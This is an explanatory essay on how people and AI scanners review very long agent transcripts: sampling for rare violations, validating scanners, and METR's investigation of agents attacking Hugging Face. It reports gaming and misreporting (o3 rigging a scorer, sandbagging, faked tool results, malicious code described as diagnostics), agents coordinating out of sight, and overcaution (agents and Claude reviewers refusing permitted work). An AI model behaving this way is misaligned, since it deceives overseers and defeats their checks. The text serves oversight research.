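In the display studies, people could check a run in minutes. A million-token transcript contains about 750,000 words, by the usual rule of thumb of four tokens to three words. Reading it once at 240 words a minute would take 52 hours, and people read code and error messages more slowly than prose. Reviewers of long runs therefore have to choose which parts to read or have software do the reading, and either choice affects what they can conclude.

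### Rare violations

Suppose a company has 10,000 runs and one in 500 breaks a rule, for a total of 20 violations. A reviewer who reads 50 runs at random has a 9.5% chance of finding at least one, because the chance that none of the 50 breaks a rule is (499/500)⁵⁰, or 90.5%. To have a 95% chance, they would have to read about 1,500 runs. If each run had a million tokens, that would take 78,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work.

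A scanner can read every run. Suppose 20 of 10,000 runs contain violations, and the scanner catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the sound runs. It would flag 18 violations and 499 sound runs, so only about one flag in 29 would be real. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help more than raising the catch rate. A perfect catch rate would add only two violations, whereas a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would cut the false alarms from 499 to 50.

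Rare violations are also hard for people to notice. The best-known evidence comes from visual search experiments, in which people look for objects such as weapons in X-ray images of luggage. They miss a larger share of the objects when few images contain one, partly because they expect to find nothing and stop looking sooner. Those searches take seconds, so they are only indirect evidence about someone who reads for hours. But violations are even rarer in transcript review. Someone reading million-token runs at random would meet one violation every 26,000 hours, and might never see a real one in their career.

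A scanner raises the share of violations among the runs a reviewer reads from one in 500 to one in 29. But a reviewer who has just dismissed 28 false alarms could easily dismiss the real case too. A company can test for this by slipping runs with known violations into the queue and counting how many its reviewers catch.

### Random runs, flagged runs or a mix

If a reviewer has time for 100 of the 10,000 runs, the way they choose those runs determines what they can learn:

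| Runs read | Violations to expect | What the reviewer can estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 0.2 | How common violations are | Probably no violation to examine |
| 100 flagged | 3.5 | What share of flags are real | No information about violations the scanner missed |
| 50 flagged, 50 unflagged | 1.8 | Both, after weighting the two groups by size | Very imprecise about missed violations |

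A random sample with no violations is only weak evidence that violations are rare. If reviewers find none in 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. In 10,000 runs, that would mean 300 violations instead of 20.

A flagged sample can make violations look more common than they are. About 3.5% of the flagged runs contain a violation, which is 17 times the true rate. If the review results don't include how the reviewer chose the runs, someone could easily report 3.5% as the agent's violation rate.

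The mix's random sample of unflagged runs can expose a broken scanner, but it can't confirm that a good one misses very little. The two missed violations are somewhere among 9,483 unflagged runs, so reading 50 of those gives about a 1% chance of finding either. Finding none rules out only that the scanner missed more than about 550.

Dubois and colleagues suggest two ways around this. A team can first run a broader scanner, such as one that flags any internet use, and have people check the flagged runs for cheating. It can also create artificial examples of categories that are rare or missing. Artificial violations may be easier to detect than real ones, though, so a high catch rate on them probably overstates the rate for real ones.

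### Seven steps to a scanner

Dubois and colleagues set out a procedure for analysing transcripts at scale and illustrate it with Inspect Scout. AISI, which built this open-source tool with Meridian Labs, describes it in *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*. The tool can run scanners over thousands of transcripts in parallel. Its ready-made scanners include ones for refusals, signs that a model knows it is being tested, and calls to tools that don't exist.

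The worked example is a cybersecurity test on which a model did unexpectedly badly:

1. Define the purpose. The team wanted to know whether it could trust the test results, so it first collected the details of the task, tools, prompts and limits.
2. Organise the transcripts. The team removed incomplete runs and built a database of 1,247 transcripts from four models.
3. Read some of them. In low-scoring runs, people found agents declining key steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" found some refusals but missed others with different wording.
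4. Refine the question. "Why did the agent fail?" became a question about refusals, with a list of signs to look for.
5. Build the scanner. A language model read each whole transcript and chose between no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and critical refusal. The team tried it on 10 transcripts, then on 20.
6. Validate it. A person labelled a subset, and Inspect Scout compared those labels with the scanner's.
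7. Use the results. The team could count refusals for each model, or rerun the affected tasks.

For an audit, the filter in step 2 needs care, because an interrupted run may be one of those that most need an explanation.

Step 3 is easy to skip, but without it the team might not have thought to build a refusal scanner. Dubois and colleagues advise reading some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others. They suggest reading perhaps five turns on either side of a particular event. They also recommend looking for oddities, such as successes that took suspiciously few steps, runs that nearly hit a limit, and agents that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.

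People are needed again in step 5 because early versions of a scanner can fail in strange ways. The refusal scanner sometimes carried on with the cybersecurity task instead of grading the transcript, which the team fixed by making the context clear in the prompt. Scanners also sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript, so the team advises requiring them to cite the relevant messages.

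In step 6, the scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting refusals. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a scanner catches most cases and most of its flags are right. The scanner chose the right one of the four categories 99.0% of the time.

These scores are excellent, but the paper's account of them is confusing. It names GPT-5 as the scanner's model, then credits the scores to Sonnet 4. It describes the validation set both as 400 transcripts and as a quarter of the dataset, which would be about 312. After seeing the results, the team widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include agents that gave up by calling the task unsolvable, then tested the scanner on the same set again. Developers who adjust a scanner to a set of examples need to test it on new ones.

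Refusals are also fairly easy to detect, because an agent that refuses usually says so. The late approval in the refund transcript would be harder to detect, since each message looks normal by itself. Dubois and colleagues recommend splitting long transcripts because scanners often perform poorly on them, but if the split put events 5 and 6 in separate pieces, a scanner could not detect their order.

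### Bringing scattered evidence together

One response is to reorganise the transcript before an AI reviewer reads it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* proposes the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. An ordinary program builds the graph without using a language model:

1. It divides the record into pieces of evidence, keeping each piece's original text, location and an identifier.
2. It groups the pieces into behaviours. In a transcript, a behaviour consists of what the user asked for, what the agent did, and the agent's response.
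3. It groups behaviours that belong to the same task, and links related groups.
4. It presents the groups to the AI reviewer, keeping the behaviours within each task in their original order.

The AI reviewer then picks out choices that the user should check and cites the evidence by its identifiers. These citations could bring together an instruction, an action and an explanation that were thousands of messages apart. But the method treats a tool call and its result as one piece of evidence. In the refund transcript, pairing them could put "granted" beside the request for approval and above the payment, the layout that hides the violation.

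The researchers tested the graph on their own benchmark, AgentMonBench. One part has 100 real coding sessions, with an answer key based on the user's later feedback. Eight models read each session up to that feedback. Depending on the model, they cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34–55% of sessions with the original transcript and 37–61% with the graph. Every model improved with the graph.

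The graph seems to help more with finding evidence than with understanding it. In another part of the benchmark, the researchers changed what a program did without making its existing tests fail. The graph raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the changed lines from 0.46 to 0.67, but the model's score for explaining the changes stayed at 0.60.

For three of the models, the average share of sessions with a correct citation fell from 67% for the shortest third of inputs to 42% for the longest third. The graph raised the share for the longest third by about 11 percentage points, less than half of the drop. The longest inputs were typically around 86,000 tokens, less than a tenth the length of a million-token transcript, so these results may be too optimistic for much longer runs.

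These experiments tested AI reviewers, so they don't show whether the graph would help a person. The closest evidence is five case studies with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In one, checks of an online service had passed only because the agent reused a saved response. With the graph-based review, Codex told the user that nobody had verified the live connection, an issue it didn't mention without the review. These five cases illustrate how the method works, but they don't measure how often it would raise false alarms or whether users would make better decisions.

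### AI reviewers on long computer tasks

*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI reviewers could tell a successful computer task from one that only looked successful. The recordings show people, not agents, working in office, design and system software. Half of the benchmark's 1,373 items have at least 121 steps.

The researchers had annotators write pairs of similar instructions and record themselves carrying out each one. They then swapped the instructions within each pair, which produced failures that looked like competent work. In one 115-step recording, the finished logo contains a pentagon, but the instruction specifies a triangle. All the steps after that mistake, including the colouring and exporting, follow the instruction.

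The table shows results for 528 items that three other models had often misjudged. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two preceding columns, so always giving the same answer would score 50%.

| AI reviewer | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.5 without tools | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
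| Qwen 3.6 27B with tools | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B without tools | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |

Tools let an AI reviewer go back to particular screenshots, as a person would. GPT-5.5 did better with the tools, but Qwen 3.6 27B was less accurate. The rest of the setup also differed between the conditions with and without tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being able to look again.

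GPT-5.5 scored 80.9%, but it also rejected 28.2% of the successful runs. At that rate, a company with 9,980 sound runs would get about 2,800 false alarms, and a high catch rate isn't much help if there are too many false alarms to handle. Real runs should be easier than this deliberately hard set, and newer models may do better.

AI reviewers were worst at recognising harmful side effects, where the task was done but something unwanted also happened. One recording in Trello and Slack included a post to a company-wide channel that the paired instruction hadn't requested. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the run and GPT-5.5 rejected it. This weakness is worrying for policy compliance because a side effect may be the only violation in an otherwise successful run.

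The researchers also removed the instructions. Qwen 3.6 27B then called 98.9% of the recordings successful, whether or not they matched the request. An AI reviewer that sees only the actions can tell that someone completed a task, but not whether it was the one requested.

The labels warrant some caution. Lù and colleagues didn't measure agreement between independent reviewers. The contractor that checked the 850 swapped recordings reported 212.5 hours of work, exactly 15 minutes per recording, which looks more like an allotted time than a measured one. It also confirmed every label. That may be because swapping instructions reliably creates failures, but a careless check could have produced the same result.

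### Catching every case or estimating how many there are

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested AI reviewers on human-labelled agent transcripts from MALT, a dataset that METR released in 2025. The tests covered reward hacking (cheating to get a better score) and sandbagging (performing badly on purpose to hide an ability). The AI reviewers included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

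At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best AI reviewers caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. In one run that they all caught, OpenAI's o3 edited a shared scoring function so that every answer would pass, and wrote in its reasoning that this would give it 100%. The sandbagging cases were more artificial, because researchers had typically told a model to sabotage the task, then edited that instruction out of its reasoning.

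Catching more misbehaviour meant accepting more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested aren't suitable where almost every case matters, but seem extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

That conclusion is reasonable for common misbehaviour, but it needs a qualification for rare violations. A company can estimate the true rate from the share of runs flagged:

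estimated rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the earlier example, this gives (5.17% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or 0.2%, which is correct. If the company believed the false-alarm rate was 4.8%, it would get 0.43%, more than double the true rate. If it believed the false-alarm rate was 5.2%, it would get a negative number. If a fifth of runs contained misbehaviour, using 4.8% instead of 5% would change the estimate only from 20% to 20.2%. So to estimate the rate of rare violations, the company would have to know its scanner's false-alarm rate more precisely than most validation sets allow.

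Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label any of the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept the wording close to the original test so that the results could be compared. Refusals like this leave transcripts unreviewed, and those may well be the ones with the worst behaviour.

### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face is a detailed example of people reviewing runs too long to read in full. The three investigators had six days on site. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, one person would need more than 30 years to read them all once. The agents had also left over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.

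They used about $400,000 of API credits, or about $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided free. OpenAI also raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, enough to process more than six transcripts of a million tokens each every second.

The AI reviewers were agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They searched the full set of transcripts twelve times, looking for a different behaviour each time, such as attacking Hugging Face, helping other agents or trying to alert a human. For every relevant entry, they wrote an explanation and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other AI reviewers read the top-rated entries and some random ones, then wrote reports. The investigators read those reports, many of the board messages, and selected transcript passages.

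#### Checking the selection

The investigators also had to check whether they had all the relevant transcripts. They started with about 285 that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test this set, they drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, but the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript in the set. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

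OpenAI then searched for every agent that had interacted with the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. In a new sample of 100 messages, the AI reviewers found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more. The investigators couldn't read enough random transcripts to understand the attack, but 100 random messages were enough to show that the first selection was badly incomplete.

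#### How the AI reviewers failed

Some failures were ordinary mistakes. One AI reviewer left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten cases, but only three to six were real.

An early search for deception missed all the faked tool results. METR discovered them during later analysis and ran a separate search, which found 96 transcripts with clear evidence of faking. Even that search missed the agent that founded the message board.

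The AI reviewers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look like routine diagnostics. The AI reviewer reporting this didn't make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI reviewer to check, it suggested that the first account might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the act.

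That second opinion came from the same model, so both opinions were likely to miss the same things. GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR didn't find any lies in the model's analysis, but couldn't rule them out.

#### How people checked the work

The investigators spot-checked the AI reviewers' claims, rewrote prompts that gave poor results, and questioned nine OpenAI researchers. When a classifier couldn't reliably separate attempts to alter logs from attempts to trick the automatic scorer, the investigators merged the two categories.

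But the AI reviewers had written well over a thousand pages. At 500 words a page, a thousand pages would take about 35 hours to read. The investigators didn't have time to read much of the analysis from three of the twelve searches. Isolated passages were also hard to understand without a lot of context, so the investigators often had to defer to the AI reviewers.

METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but says the investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time available. Both claims seem right, so it is important to report which findings a person verified. METR does this in many places in its published account, for example by attributing a claim to an AI reviewer or admitting that nobody had inspected the input to a classifier.

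#### What outside reviewers need access to

The tracing test was possible only because OpenAI shared a second record, the message board. After the first visit, METR sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data to check whether it had seen all the relevant activity. It also offered to go ahead without that data and describe the limitation. OpenAI at first preferred this quicker option, but later collected the broader data and answered most of a second, similar proposal.

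The investigators still couldn't query the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI's cybersecurity filters hindered the analysis until the company provided a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without them. METR also admits that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected some of its drafting and redaction choices, though it stands by its conclusions.

METR had done a review inside a company before. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier external evaluations. The Hugging Face case suggests that access to transcripts is not enough when there are too many to read. Outside reviewers also need to know how the company selected the transcripts and to have an independent record to check that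 selection against.

### Can links make delegation safe?

The main reason to delegate the reading to AI is that there is too much for people to read. A person who reads every run in full will cover only a tiny share of them, and will probably miss rare violations even in those. An AI reviewer can search every run for one behaviour, then search them all again for another.

The objection is that the person then reviews a summary by a fallible reader. If the AI reviewer has misunderstood an action or left it out, the person may have no sign of this, and summaries can also make people more confident in their mistakes. A common reply is that every claim in the summary can link to its source passage, so that the person can check it. How well this works depends on the claim:

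| Claim in the summary | What the link lets a person check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent issued a $240 refund" | Whether the tool call and its result exist | Little, apart from the limits of the record itself |
| "The supervisor approved the refund" | Whether the word "granted" appears | The approval came after the payment |
| "The agent submitted diagnostics" | Whether the agent described its code that way | The description was false |
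| "No agent tried to alert a human" | Nothing, because there is no passage to link to | The search missed a case |

Links therefore protect well against invented evidence but less well against misleading interpretation, because a passage may seem to support a claim until the reader sees what came before or after it. A link that opens the passage with its surrounding messages and timestamps would help with the refund. It might not be enough for the malicious code, because some of the evidence, including stolen credentials, was elsewhere in the run.

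Links can't show what the AI reviewer missed, so to check a claim that something didn't happen, the person needs to know what question the reviewer had to answer, which runs it covered, and how many known cases it found in a test. A second search with a different model could also help, if the two models don't miss the same things.

In the example with 10,000 runs, good links might let a reviewer settle each flag in two minutes. All 517 flags would then take about 17 hours, a third of the time needed to read one transcript of a million tokens. The reviewer could dismiss the 499 false alarms and confirm the 18 real violations, but none of the links would lead to the two violations the scanner missed.
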